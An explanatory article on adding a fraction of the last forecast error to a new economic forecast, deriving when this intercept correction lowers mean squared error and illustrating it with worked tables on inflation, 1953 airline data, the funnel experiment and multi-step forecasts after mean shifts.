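# Adding the last forecast error to a new forecast: when it removes bias and when it adds noise

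## What the adjustment does and what it is meant to repair

Last-error adjustment adds all or part of the previous forecast's error to the next forecast. Economists who forecast with statistical models have done this, in one form or another, since at least the 1960s.

Suppose a forecaster predicts inflation of 2.0 per cent for the first quarter and it comes out at 2.6. The forecast was 0.6 points too low. For the second quarter the forecaster's usual method gives 2.1. Adding the whole miss raises this to 2.7, and adding half of it gives 2.4. The fraction added is the correction factor, k, which runs from 0 (no adjustment) to 1 (the full error):

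adjusted forecast = original forecast + k × last forecast error

The adjustment adds the last forecast error to the new forecast, whatever caused the error. This makes it easy to use, but it can also make the forecast worse. If inflation has risen permanently and the usual method has not caught up, the adjustment keeps the new forecast from missing in the same way. But if a bad harvest raised food prices for only one quarter, the adjustment adds that temporary rise to the next quarter's forecast.

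### Measuring a miss

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. Some older work, such as *An Analysis of the Forecasting Properties of U.S. Econometric Models* (Evans, Haitovsky and colleagues, 1972), uses predicted minus actual, so the same adjustment subtracts the last error instead of adding it.

The forecast origin is the date when someone makes a forecast, and the horizon is the number of periods from the origin to the date being forecast. Each horizon has its own errors. A forecaster can measure the error of a year-ahead forecast only when the year is over, so the latest error at that horizon comes from a forecast made a year earlier.

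Bias is the average forecast error. Take four errors of +0.6, +0.2, +0.5 and −0.1. Their average is +0.3, so these forecasts ran too low. The errors also scatter around that average, and the error variance measures the scatter as the mean squared distance from it, here 0.075. Squaring the four errors themselves and averaging gives the mean squared forecast error, or MSFE, here 0.165. The three numbers always fit together:

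MSFE = bias² + error variance (0.165 = 0.09 + 0.075)

This identity matters because an adjustment that lowers the first term can raise the second. The square root of the MSFE, the RMSFE, is back in percentage points and is about 0.41 in the example. Relative RMSFE is the RMSFE of the adjusted forecasts divided by that of the originals, so a value below 1 means that the adjustment helped. If adjustment had reduced the RMSFE from 0.41 to 0.33, the relative RMSFE would be about 0.8. For forecasts several steps ahead, Clements and Hendry (1996) warn in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* that MSFE can favour one method for the level of a series, such as the price index, and another for its changes, such as inflation.

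Autocorrelation of errors is the correlation between one error and the next. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, find it in the monthly forecasts of passenger miles flown in 1953 that Bates and Granger used in 1969 to show the value of averaging two forecasts. The averaged forecast was too high in every month from June to December, and its errors had an autocorrelation of about 0.54.

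Forecast errors can be autocorrelated even when the forecasts are unbiased over the whole period. A forecaster who is too low for three years and too high for the next three may have an average error near zero, yet in most quarters the last error would have shown the likely sign of the next. The forecasts are biased within each three-year stretch, and adding the last error is meant to correct this temporary kind of bias as much as a permanent one.

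### Why errors come in runs

If a forecaster made full use of everything known at the forecast origin, one-period-ahead errors would show no pattern. They often do show one, and the most damaging cause is a location shift, a lasting change in a variable's average level. Suppose inflation averages 2 per cent for eighty quarters and then begins to average 3. A method that forecasts the historical average is now a full point too low. Re-estimating the average hardly helps at first, because after four quarters at the new level it is still only 2.05. Clements and Hendry (1995), in *Macro-Economic Forecasting and Modelling*, show in general that an unnoticed change in a model's constant produces a persistent bias. Hendry and Clements (2001), in *Economic Forecasting*, list nine sources of forecast error, including badly measured data and badly estimated coefficients, and rank location shifts as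 the worst.

In 2021, for example, annualised monthly consumer price inflation in the United States averaged almost 7 per cent. Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, fitted a simple time-series model to a long run of data and got a flat forecast of about 3.5 per cent, because the decades of low and steady inflation before 2020 dominated the sample.

A missing variable can also produce a run of errors. If import costs climb for a year and the inflation equation has no term for them, the forecast will be too low every quarter until the climb ends. Hendry (1997), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, shows that a model that omits variables can still be right on average, as long as those variables keep returning to a fixed mean, though its forecasts are less accurate than they could be. Its errors then cancel over a long record but still come in runs.

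Forecasters themselves can be slow to revise. Clements and Hendry suggest in the 1995 paper that some adjust their figures to stay near the consensus, or to avoid a large change after news, so successive forecasts of the same event move too smoothly. The Blue Chip consensus, a monthly average of professional forecasts, put 2021 inflation at 2.0 per cent in January 2021 and at 4.6 per cent in December, and it rose every month in between, according to figures Stevanović tabulates. Part of that may be bad luck, since the inflation data kept surprising people, but eleven revisions in the same direction are also consistent with slow revision.

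Bias can also arise when a statistical agency revises the level of a series, because an equation estimated on the old figures will miss by a roughly constant amount until someone re-estimates it.

### What the last error contains

After a location shift, the last error has two parts. Clements and Hendry write it out in the 1996 paper as the change in the equation's constant (and in its trend, if it has one) plus the whole of that period's random disturbance:

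last error = lasting part + chance part

The forecaster observes only the sum of the lasting and chance parts of the error. In the inflation example, suppose that 0.4 of the 0.6 reflects a lasting rise and 0.2 was chance. In the second quarter the 0.4 is still there, a new chance disturbance adds 0.1, and inflation comes out at 2.6. If instead the entire 0.6 was chance, only the new 0.1 is added and inflation comes out at 2.2. The forecaster cannot tell these two cases apart when making the second forecast.

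| Second-quarter forecast | Error if 0.4 of the miss lasts (outcome 2.6) | Error if none of it lasts (outcome 2.2) |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment: 2.1 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Half the miss added: 2.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| All of the miss added: 2.7 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

In every entry, the adjusted error is the new error minus k times the old one, a rule Liu and Vasnev state for k = 0.5. With full adjustment and a lasting rise, the 0.4 cancels, leaving the new chance part minus the old one, 0.1 − 0.2. With no lasting rise, there is nothing to remove, and the adjustment only carries the old chance part into the forecast.

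"Lasting" can mean more than one thing. Clements and Hendry consider a mean that has shifted and stays at its new level, so the same shortfall recurs until the model changes. Liu and Vasnev treat the error as a fixed fraction of the previous error plus an innovation, the part nobody could have foreseen. With a fraction of 0.5, a miss of 0.6 leads the forecaster to expect a miss of 0.3 next quarter and 0.15 the quarter after. The arithmetic of the adjustment is the same in both cases, but the reason for making it differs, and so does the natural choice of k. The forecaster would add the full error if the last miss measures a shift, and a fraction estimated from past errors if misses fade.

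### Names, and two kinds of correction

Each equation in a statistical model of the economy has a constant term, or intercept. Adding a number to the equation's forecast has the same effect as raising its intercept, so econometricians use the term intercept correction for adding a model's recent error to its equation over the forecast period. One period ahead, in a single equation, this gives the same result as adding the error to the finished forecast. Further ahead, the results can differ because the correction also feeds through the model's lags and into its other equations.

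American model builders of the 1960s and 1970s called this "constant adjustment". It is also called an "add factor", a term still used in software. *Using Add Factors*, a manual page for the widely used econometrics package EViews, explains how to set add factors so that a model reproduces actual historical values. Hendry and Clements also record less friendly names, including "con factor" and "cheat term".

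Forecasters used this adjustment before there was a theory of it. Clements and Hendry trace the practice through Henri Theil's *Economic Forecasts and Policy* (1961) and Lawrence Klein's *An Essay on the Theory of Economic Prediction* (1971). They also quote the economist Robin Marris, who worried in 1954 about model operators "becoming wedded to belief in the stability of relationships" that were not stable. Some forecasters learned this only through experience. When Michael Evans began forecasting with an early version of the Wharton model of the US economy in 1963, he did not adjust any of its constants. In a 1972 study, Evans and colleagues attribute this to "a certain naivete of the forecaster at that time" and remark that newcomers to the business typically share it.

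Corrections are usually divided into automatic ones, which use past errors to offset a persistent fault in the model, and discretionary ones, which are meant to allow for future events (Lundquist and Eck, 2024, *Volatility Forecasting Using Similarity-based Parameter Correction and Aggregated Shock Information*). Haitovsky, Treyz and Su (1974) give examples of both in *Forecasts with Quarterly Macroeconomic Models*. One automatic rule, used at Wharton, averaged an equation's last two errors and applied the result unchanged at every horizon. Another, used by the US Office of Business Economics, scaled the correction by the autocorrelation of the errors and shrank it as the horizon grew.

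Their example of outside knowledge is a dock strike, which cuts imports while it lasts and lifts them above normal afterwards, as the backlog clears. A forecaster who knows about the strike can lower the import equation's forecast for its duration and raise it later. In the first quarter after the strike, an automatic rule would lower the forecast because imports had just come in below it, even though they were about to jump.

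In practice, a published forecast often contains both automatic and judgmental adjustments, though only the automatic part is last-error adjustment. According to Evans and colleagues, the Wharton and Office of Business Economics forecasters chose future values for the variables their models did not explain, changed constants for reasons ranging from strikes to runs of past errors, and sometimes revisited these choices when the result looked implausible.

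The term "intercept correction" also covers methods that do not use the last error. Stevanović, for example, corrects a forecast for 2021 with errors from 1978 and 1979. *postshock* (2026), which presents a software package for forecasting after sudden shocks, distinguishes its method from a typical intercept correction, which takes its adjustment from a discrepancy already visible in the series being forecast. The package uses other, "donor" series instead.

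### Not the same thing as an error-correction model

In the many economic models called "error-correction models", the "error" is the gap between a variable and the level implied by an estimated long-run relationship, not a forecast error. For instance, when wages are above the level implied by their long-run relationship with prices, the model forecasts slower wage growth until the gap closes.

Clements and Hendry prefer the name "equilibrium-correction model" to "error-correction model" because the model corrects towards its estimated equilibrium even after the true one has moved. Suppose the estimated long-run inflation rate is 2 per cent, the true one has risen to 3, and the model closes half of any gap each quarter. If inflation stays at 3, the model forecasts 2.5 every quarter and the error is always +0.5. A last-error adjustment is meant to repair this kind of run of same-signed errors.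 Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) point out in *Forecasting* that almost every regression equation has some long-run mean built into it, so the problem is widespread.

### The question, and what can answer it

Hendry and Clements note that under the old textbook assumptions, in which the model represents the economy well and the economy does not change, only judgements based on advance warning, such as notice of a tax change or a strike, should improve a forecast. Recent errors would be pure chance, and adding them back would do harm. The case for the adjustment therefore depends on models being wrong or out of date. *A theory of intercept corrections* (Clements and Hendry, 1998) builds its general account of forecasters' adjustments on that premise. The adjustment is worthwhile only if the original forecasts are wrong by enough, and for long enough, that the benefit of removing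 the lasting part of the last error outweighs the harm of adding its chance part to the new forecast.

Algebra gives exact conditions for when the adjustment helps, and simulations can check them, but only for the kind of shift the analyst has assumed. Researchers can instead estimate a real model on data up to a break, such as the British recession of 1979–81, and run it forward with and without corrections. This tests the adjustment on real data, but the researchers chose the break knowing that it had happened. Forecasting teams' files record the adjustments professionals made under pressure, but the automatic and discretionary parts are mixed together unless someone recomputes the forecasts without them. Surveys such as the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters provide long series of real forecasts to which a researcher can apply a fixed rule.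 Crises produce the largest errors, but they are rare and not much alike.

All of these tests on actual data can mislead if the data have since been revised. The 2.6 per cent in the inflation example is a first estimate, which the statistical office may later revise to 2.4. A forecaster in the second quarter would have added 0.6, but a researcher using the revised figure would add 0.4 and might judge a correction that nobody could have made at the time. Petropoulos and colleagues caution that revised data can make a method look better than it would have been in use. A fair test uses real-time data, the figures available on the day of the forecast.

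## When adding the last error makes the next forecast more accurate

Whether adding the last error makes a one-period-ahead forecast more accurate depends on the original forecasts' bias b, their error variance s² and the autocorrelation r of their errors. Suppose for now that all three stay constant. Each error is then b plus a chance part that averages zero.

In the adjusted error, the new error minus k times the old one, both parts contain b, so a bias of (1 − k)b remains. The chance parts leave the new one minus k times the old one. The new one contributes s² to the variance and the old one contributes k²s², because multiplying a quantity by k multiplies its variance by k². If the two are positively correlated, they partly cancel, which takes off 2krs². Squaring the remaining bias and adding the variance gives

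adjusted MSFE = (1 − k)²b² + s²(1 + k² − 2kr)

If b = 0.5, s = 1 and r = 0, the forecasts are half a point too low on average, and each chance part is independent of the one before. Without adjustment, the MSFE is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Adding the whole last error removes the bias, but the new forecast's error then contains two chance parts instead of one, and the MSFE rises to 2.00. Adding a fifth of the last error gives a squared bias of 0.16 and a variance of 1.04, for an MSFE of 1.20, slightly lower than without adjustment.

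A fifth is the best factor in this case. Expanding the squares in the formula and collecting the terms in k gives

adjusted MSFE = (b² + s²) × (1 + k² − 2kk*), where k* = (b² + rs²) / (b² + s²)

As k increases from 0, the MSFE falls until k reaches k*, then rises, returning to its starting value at 2k*. Any factor between 0 and 2k* therefore lowers the MSFE, and any larger factor raises it. In the example, k* is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so the break-even factor is 0.4.

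The best factor k* is also the average product of successive errors divided by the average squared error. Bias and positive autocorrelation both make successive errors tend to share a sign, and both raise k*. A forecaster can choose k without working out which of the two is responsible.

### The break-even rules

With full adjustment (k = 1), the MSFE is 2s²(1 − r), whatever the bias. Without adjustment, it is b² + s². If the errors are uncorrelated, full adjustment therefore lowers the MSFE only when the bias is larger than s, the standard deviation of the errors. A bias that large would give about 84 per cent of the errors the same sign if they were normally distributed. If the forecasts are unbiased, full adjustment lowers the MSFE only when r is above 0.5.

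Half adjustment asks for much less. It pays when k* is above 0.25, which for unbiased forecasts means an autocorrelation above 0.25, and for uncorrelated errors a bias above about 0.58 standard deviations. These are the values of the MSFE when s = 1:

| Bias b | Autocorrelation r | No adjustment | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | Best factor k* | MSFE at k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
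| 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.31 | 2.00 | 0.2 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.00 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 0.8 | 1.80 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.36 |

The best possible adjustment lowers the MSFE by a share of k*². When k* is 0.2, the MSFE falls by 4 per cent and the RMSFE by about 2 per cent, which few users of a forecast would notice. The RMSFE falls by 13 per cent when k* is 0.5 and by 40 per cent when it is 0.8. But if the errors are unbiased and uncorrelated, full adjustment (k = 1) doubles the MSFE and raises the RMSFE by 41 per cent. A forecaster who is unsure whether the errors show any pattern therefore risks a larger loss of accuracy with k = 1 than with k = 0.5.

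The autocorrelation r is negative when a series regularly swings back after a miss, as imports did in the dock-strike example. Unless the bias is large enough to offset this, k* is also negative, and every positive factor makes the forecast worse.

### Passenger miles in 1953

The airline data of Bates and Granger, which Liu and Vasnev reuse, are short enough to follow month by month. The table lists the errors of the averaged forecast, then its errors after adding half of the previous month's error, and then its errors after adding all of it. The first two columns come from Liu and Vasnev, and the third applies the same rule with k = 1. The January adjustment uses the error for December 1952, which was 2.75.

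| Month | Original error | Half the last error added | All of it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | −1 | −2.375 | −3.75 |
| February | −2 | −1.5 | −1 |
| March | 21 | 22 | 23 |
| April | 20 | 9.5 | −1 |
| May | −3 | −13 | −23 |
| June | −19.5 | −18 | −16.5 |
| July | −7 | 2.75 | 12.5 |
| August | −7 | −3.5 | 0 |
| September | −11.5 | −8 | −4.5 |
| October | −9.5 | −3.75 | 2 |
| November | −12 | −7.25 | −2.5 |
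| December | −10 | −4 | 2 |
| MSFE | 150 | 103 | 128 |

Half adjustment cut the MSFE by 31 per cent, and full adjustment cut it by less than half as much. Averaging the two forecasts had already cut it by 20 per cent, from 188 for the better of the two to 150.

These results agree with the formula. The average error over the year was about −3.5, so squared bias accounts for only 12 of the 150, and nearly all the gain came from the autocorrelation of about 0.54. In hindsight, the best factor was 0.58, which would have given an MSFE of 102.6, compared with 103.5 for a factor of one half. The MSFE changes little near its minimum, so a roughly right factor does almost as well as the best one.

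The adjustment failed in May. April traffic was 20 above the forecast, but May traffic was 3 below. Half adjustment raised the May forecast by 10, which turned a miss of −3 into −13. Full adjustment turned it into −23, as large as any miss in the table. When a large error does not recur, adjusting for it makes the next month's forecast worse, and the damage grows with the square of the amount added.

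For any single forecast, the adjustment helps only if the next error has the same sign as the last one and is more than half as large as the amount added. The sign changed in January, March and May, the three months in which half adjustment hurt. In July the sign stayed the same, but the error shrank from −19.5 to −7. Subtracting the full 19.5 from the forecast increased the miss, while subtracting half reduced it to 2.75.

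Twelve months of data are little evidence, and more than half of the year's net gain came from April, when half adjustment cut the squared error from 400 to 90. The run of negative errors from June to December is more convincing, because half adjustment improved the forecast in all seven months.

### Which error to add back

From January onwards, a forecaster who adjusts has two errors each month. In January 1953 the original forecast was 1 too high and the adjusted forecast was 2.375 too high. The formula and the table both use the original forecast's error. Many forecasters would use the adjusted forecast's error instead, because they published that forecast.

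The result then depends on whether the forecaster keeps the old correction. Suppose the original forecast is always exactly 1 too low. The forecaster adds the full error of 1, and the next published forecast has an error of 0. If the forecaster now replaces the old correction with that 0, the full bias returns, and the published errors run 1, 0, 1, 0. If the forecaster adds only half of each error (k = 0.5), they settle at 0.67, so a third of the bias is gone and the rest remains. If the forecaster instead keeps the old correction and adds half of each new published error to it, the errors run 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and shrink toward 0.

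A classroom exercise shows how much this choice matters when there is no bias to remove. The quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming described dropping marbles through a funnel at a target and moving the funnel after each drop to make up for the last miss. Reshef, in *The Funnel Experiment*, reproduces one set of fifteen drops. With the funnel left over the target, the average squared miss is 7.6. Moving the funnel from its current position by the size of the last miss, in the opposite direction, raises the average to 20.7. In a long series the average would double, as it does in the formula with k = 1, so the increase in these fifteen drops was somewhat larger by chance. Making the same move from the target each time, which discards the old correction, raises the average to 84.7. The marble then lands on alternate sides of the target, up to 16 units away, because each move passes on all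 the earlier chance errors.

So a forecaster who works from published errors should add to the existing correction. When the original forecast is a constant, this produces one of the best-known forecasting methods. Suppose the original is 2 per cent every quarter. The published forecast is 2 plus the running correction, and each quarter the correction changes by k times the published error:

new forecast = old forecast + k × error of the old forecast

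Adding a fraction of the last error to the last forecast is called simple exponential smoothing. In an example from *Forecasting with Single Exponential Smoothing*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the forecast was 71.7, the outcome 70 and the fraction 0.1, so the error is −1.7 and the next forecast is 71.5. Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, calls this the "error-correction form". Its error is a forecast error, unlike the error in an error-correction model. Textbooks more often define the method as a weighted average of the latest outcome and the old forecast, which gives identical forecasts. According to Gardner, Robert G. Brown first developed the method for the US Navy during the Second World War to track submarines.

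If the original forecast comes from a model and changes over time, the same procedure smooths the model's errors instead. The running correction is then a weighted average of all the model's past errors, with the heaviest weight on the latest. At k = 1 only the latest error counts, which is the same as adding the original forecast's full last error. Below 1 the procedure has an advantage if the bias lasts, because the correction eventually reaches the whole of b. With b = 0.5, s = 1 and uncorrelated errors, k = 0.2 eventually brings the MSFE down to 1.11, compared with 1.20 from adding a fifth of the original's last error. The adjustment is slow, and about a third of the bias is still in the forecast after five periods.

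Smoothing gives the best possible forecast for one kind of series, whose model SAS's software documentation, *Equations for the Smoothing Models*, identifies as ARIMA(0,1,1). In that model, a fraction of each period's surprise stays in the level of the series permanently, and the rest is gone the next period. The smoothing fraction should equal the fraction that stays. If a fifth of every surprise lasts, the forecaster should add a fifth of every error to the forecast and keep it there.

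Exponential smoothing can leave a pattern in its own errors. The NIST page smooths a series that climbs from 6.4 to 22.4 over ten periods, using a smoothing fraction of 0.3. The forecast is too low in each of the last eight periods, by 7 to 9 points towards the end, because it lags behind the rising series. Adding the full last error to each of those eight forecasts would cut their MSFE from about 28 to about 9. The exponential smoothing forecast for the 1953 airline data had the same weakness, and Liu and Vasnev put the autocorrelation of its errors at 0.77. A method that already adjusts for its last error can still gain from adding that error again if its adjustments have been too small.

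### Errors that overlap

Everything so far concerns forecasts one period ahead, where the forecaster knows the last error before making the next forecast. For forecasts further ahead, the autocorrelation in a table of past errors can be misleading.

In a random walk, each period's change is an unpredictable shock, so the best forecast at any horizon is the latest value. A forecast made in March for May will miss by the sum of the April and May shocks, and one made in April for June will miss by the sum of the May and June shocks. Both errors include the May shock, and because the shocks are equally variable, the errors have a correlation of 0.5. A researcher who lists two-month errors in order of target month will find this autocorrelation even though every forecast was the best one possible.

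By the formula, an autocorrelation of 0.5 calls for adding half the last error, which would reduce the MSFE by 25 per cent. Someone forecasting two months ahead can't achieve this reduction, because the last error isn't known in time. In April, a forecast for June would need the error for May. The latest two-month error available is that of the February forecast for April, which consists of the March and April shocks. The error of the June forecast will consist of the May and June shocks. The two errors share no shocks, so adding the old one only adds noise. Adding half of it raises the MSFE by 25 per cent, and adding all of it doubles the MSFE.

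| Two-month forecast | Shocks in its error | Known in April? |
|---|---|---|
| February, for April | March, April | Yes |
| March, for May | April, May | No |
| April, for June | May, June | No |

The illusion is stronger at longer horizons. With quarterly data, the errors of successive year-ahead forecasts of a random walk share three of their four shocks, so their correlation is 0.75. The correlation falls to 0.5 for errors two quarters apart, 0.25 for three and zero for four. The latest year-ahead error a forecaster can observe comes from the forecast made four quarters earlier, so it is uncorrelated with the error of the new forecast.

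The result also holds for series with a stable mean and variance. For these series, *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) cites the established finding that the errors of the best linear forecasts h periods ahead are at most "MA(h−1)", so two errors can be correlated only if their target dates are less than h periods apart. The target date of the last observed error is at least h periods before that of the new forecast, so the two errors are uncorrelated.

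For forecasts h periods ahead, the r in the formula therefore has to be the correlation between errors whose target dates are h periods apart. Liu and Vasnev estimate their correction factor this way. If that correlation is clearly positive, the forecasts are inefficient or biased, and adjusting them can help. If the errors for neighbouring target dates are correlated but those h periods apart are not, the adjustment has nothing to correct. Slow publication causes the same problem for forecasts one period ahead, because a forecaster working before last quarter's figure is out has to use an older error.

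### The best correction, and the cost of estimating it

Adding a fraction of the last error is only one way to use what a forecaster knows. Liu and Vasnev prove that, for any original forecast and any information the forecaster has at the origin, the correction that minimises the MSFE is the expected value of the next error given that information.

The proof is short. After the best correction, the remaining error is something that nobody with that information could have foreseen, so it averages zero whatever the forecaster knew. If the forecaster adds some other amount c, the new error is this unforeseeable part plus the gap between the best correction and c. The two are uncorrelated, so their squares simply add:

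MSFE with c = MSFE with the best correction + average of (best correction − c)²

Setting c to zero gives the extra average squared error from not adjusting, which equals the average squared size of the best correction. An adjustment can therefore improve accuracy if, and only if, the next error is at least sometimes predictable.

The theorem also shows that two forecasters with the same information who both apply the best correction end up with the same forecast, the expected outcome, even if one began with a careful model and the other with a guess. Finding the best correction is therefore as hard as finding the best forecast.

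Suppose the forecaster knows b and r, and the expected error moves in a straight line with the last one. The best correction is then

(1 − r) × b + r × last error

The best correction that combines a constant for the bias with a fraction of the last error for the autocorrelation leaves an MSFE of s²(1 − r²). In the first example, where b = 0.5 and r = 0, this correction adds 0.5 every time and ignores the last error. Its MSFE is 1.00, compared with 1.20 for the best last-error adjustment. Last-error adjustment does worse because it has no constant, so the latest error, including its chance part, has to serve as the estimate of the bias. However, it does not require a known bias.

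In practice, forecasters have to estimate these quantities, and Liu and Vasnev are explicit that errors in estimation can cancel the gain. Their own estimate of the correction factor is the historical version of k*: the sum of the products of successive errors, divided by the sum of the squared earlier errors. To see what an imperfect factor costs, divide the adjusted MSFE by the original one. This ratio, the relative MSFE, is

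relative MSFE = 1 − k*² + (k − k*)²

The middle term is the gain from the best factor, and the last term is the loss from missing it. If forecasts are unbiased and their errors have an autocorrelation of 0.2, the best factor reduces the mean squared error by 4 per cent. By the standard large-sample approximation, a factor estimated from 25 past errors typically misses the right value by about 0.2. The square of that is also 4 per cent, so six years of quarterly errors would give the forecaster no gain on average. With an autocorrelation of 0.6, the best factor reduces the mean squared error by 36 per cent, and estimating it from 25 errors loses less than 3 of those points. Using 0.5 without estimating anything loses only 1. This is why Liu and Vasnev recommend starting with a simple fixed fraction and suggest one half.

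### When the pattern in the errors changes

Liu and Vasnev also simulated the adjustment. They generated errors for two forecasts over 120 periods, equivalent to ten years of monthly data, and repeated this 5,000 times for each setting. Each error was a fixed fraction (the persistence) of the previous error, plus a new normally distributed shock. All the errors had an expected value of zero, so the simulation tests the autocorrelation part of the formula but not bias. The researchers averaged the two forecasts and corrected the average, once with a fixed factor of 0.5 and once with a factor re-estimated each period from all the errors up to that point.

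Both corrections made the average worse when neither forecast had much persistence, but both helped in most other settings. The estimated factor did better than the fixed one only in a narrow range of moderate persistence, and the fixed factor gave most of the available gain.

In a second experiment, the persistence changed halfway through, after period 60, and neither method had information about the change. In the first case, the two persistences fell from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.1. In the second, they rose by the same amounts. In the third, one forecast kept its persistence of 0.8 while the other's dropped from 0.6 to 0.1. The entries are relative MSFEs.

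| Persistence | Factor | All 120 periods | After the change | First 12 periods after | Later periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fall | Fixed 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.11 |
| Both fall | Estimated | 0.74 | 1.21 | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| Both rise | Fixed 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Both rise | Estimated | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| One falls | Fixed 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| One falls | Estimated | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

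The formula accounts for most of these numbers. When both persistences fall, the autocorrelation of the averaged forecast's errors drops from about 0.73 to about 0.15. The break-even factor is then about 0.3, so a fixed factor of 0.5 should raise the MSFE by 10 per cent, close to the 11 per cent in the simulation. When only one forecast changes, the persistent forecast dominates the average because it also has the larger errors. The autocorrelation therefore stays near 0.6, and the correction still helps.

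When persistence falls, the estimated factor does worse than the fixed one because it starts higher and comes down slowly. It is near 0.73 just before the change. Afterwards, the sums used to estimate it still include 60 old errors, which have more weight than the new ones because persistent errors are larger. At period 120 the estimate would still be around 0.54. Re-estimating from only the last 20 or 25 errors would drop the old pattern sooner, but the estimation error would then be about 0.2, as worked out above, which is larger than the new best factor.

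In the column for all 120 periods, either correction appears to cut the MSFE by about a quarter when both persistences fall, but over the last 60 periods the forecaster would have done better without it. A good long-run record is weak evidence that the adjustment still works, so recent errors need checking separately.

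## Shifts in the mean and forecasts several steps ahead

So far the bias has been constant and the forecast has looked one period ahead. After a shift in the mean, the bias starts on a particular date, and a model that builds each quarter's forecast on its forecast for the quarter before passes the bias along and enlarges it. Clements and Hendry worked out in the 1996 paper how corrections behave in that case. They used systems of several variables with trends, but a model of one variable shows most of the logic:

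next value = intercept + f × current value + chance part

The persistence coefficient f, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of this quarter's value that carries over to the next. The chance parts are independent, each with variance s². The mean of the series is the intercept divided by 1 − f.

Suppose f is 0.8 and the intercept is 0.4, so inflation averages 2 per cent. In the latest quarter with data, the intercept rises by d = 0.2, which will eventually take the mean to 3. Leaving chance aside, inflation comes out at 2.2 against a forecast of 2.0, so the last error is 0.2. The model keeps its old intercept and forecasts the next four quarters from 2.2:

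| Quarters ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 2.36 | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.67 |
| Uncorrected forecast | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.08 |
| Error | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Inflation climbs towards 3 while the forecast sinks back towards 2. At each step the model leaves out the 0.2 and also carries forward 0.8 of the previous step's shortfall, so the bias at horizon h is

bias = A × d, where A = 1 + f + f² + … + f^(h−1)

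The usual correction adds the last error to the equation at every step, which amounts to raising the intercept by 0.2. In this example it reproduces the path of inflation exactly. In practice the last error is d plus a chance part, and the correction multiplies both by A. It removes a squared bias of A²d² and adds a variance of A²s². If V stands for the variance that future chance parts cause in any case, which is s² × (1 + f² + … + f^(2(h−1))), then

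MSFE without correction = V + A²d²

MSFE with correction = V + A²s²

The factor A² appears in both, so the correction helps on average at every horizon if the shift exceeds one standard deviation of the chance part, and at no horizon if it is smaller. The same rule holds for one-step forecasts with a constant bias and uncorrelated errors. The shift that matters here is the shift in the intercept, which can be much smaller than the shift in the mean. In the example, the mean moves by one point but the intercept by only 0.2. If s is 0.3, the correction does harm on average, even though the mean has moved by more than three standard deviations.

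How much the correction can help or hurt depends on the horizon. With f = 0.8 and h = 4, A is 2.95 and V is about 2.3s², and the corrected forecast has an MSFE of 11.0s² whatever the size of the shift. If there was no shift, the correction multiplies the MSFE by almost five, compared with two for a forecast one step ahead. If the shift was two standard deviations, the correction cuts the MSFE from 37.2s² to 11.0s².

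A forecaster can also add only a fraction k of the last error at each step. The best k is d²/(d² + s²) at every horizon. For a shift of exactly one standard deviation, full correction and no correction both give an MSFE of 11.0s², and adding half of the error lowers it to 6.7s².

### Correcting only part of the path

Clements and Hendry compare this constant correction with three cheaper ones. A forecaster can adjust only the first step and let the model carry the effect forward, or adjust only the forecast for the final quarter. The tapered version adds the full error at the first step and less at each later one, for example half, a quarter and an eighth. Each scheme ends up adding some multiple of the last error to the four-quarter-ahead forecast. The table gives that multiple for f = 0.8, the bias that remains, and the MSFE in units of s² for three sizes of shift:

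| Scheme | Multiple of last error added | Remaining bias | MSFE, no shift | MSFE, d = s | MSFE, d = 2s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 2.95d | 2.3 | 11.0 | 37.2 |
| First step only | 0.51 | 2.44d | 2.6 | 8.5 | 26.4 |
| Final step only | 1.00 | 1.95d | 3.3 | 7.1 | 18.6 |
| Tapered by half | 1.16 | 1.80d | 3.7 | 6.9 | 16.5 |
| Constant | 2.95 | 0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |

Adjusting only the first step has little effect on accuracy a year ahead, because the model's forecast returns to the old mean over the next three quarters. The constant correction is the only one that removes the whole bias, so it must be the most accurate if the shift is large enough, as Clements and Hendry conclude. Here that happens at about 1.5 standard deviations. For smaller shifts, the partial corrections are more accurate because each adds less noise.

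Two details in the 1996 paper do not hold in this simple case. With one variable, adjusting only the final step leaves a smaller bias than adjusting only the first, by the factor f, but Clements and Hendry write that it leaves a larger one. A correction with no taper is identical to the constant correction, which adds the most variance, but their variance formula for the tapered scheme implies that an untapered correction adds none. The table uses the direct calculation instead.

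### Differences and the no-change forecast

If f is 0, the model's forecast is the historical mean. The last error is the latest outcome minus that mean, so adding all of it to the forecast gives the latest outcome, which is the no-change forecast. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2008) show this in *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks*.

With persistence, the intercept cancels in the same way. The corrected one-step forecast becomes

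latest value + f × latest change

In the inflation example this is 2.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 2.36. Differencing the estimated model, that is, using it to forecast the change in the change, gives the same formula. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) prove this equivalence for systems of several variables in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*. It explains why the correction works after a shift without an estimate of the new intercept, which the latest data already contain along with the latest chance part.

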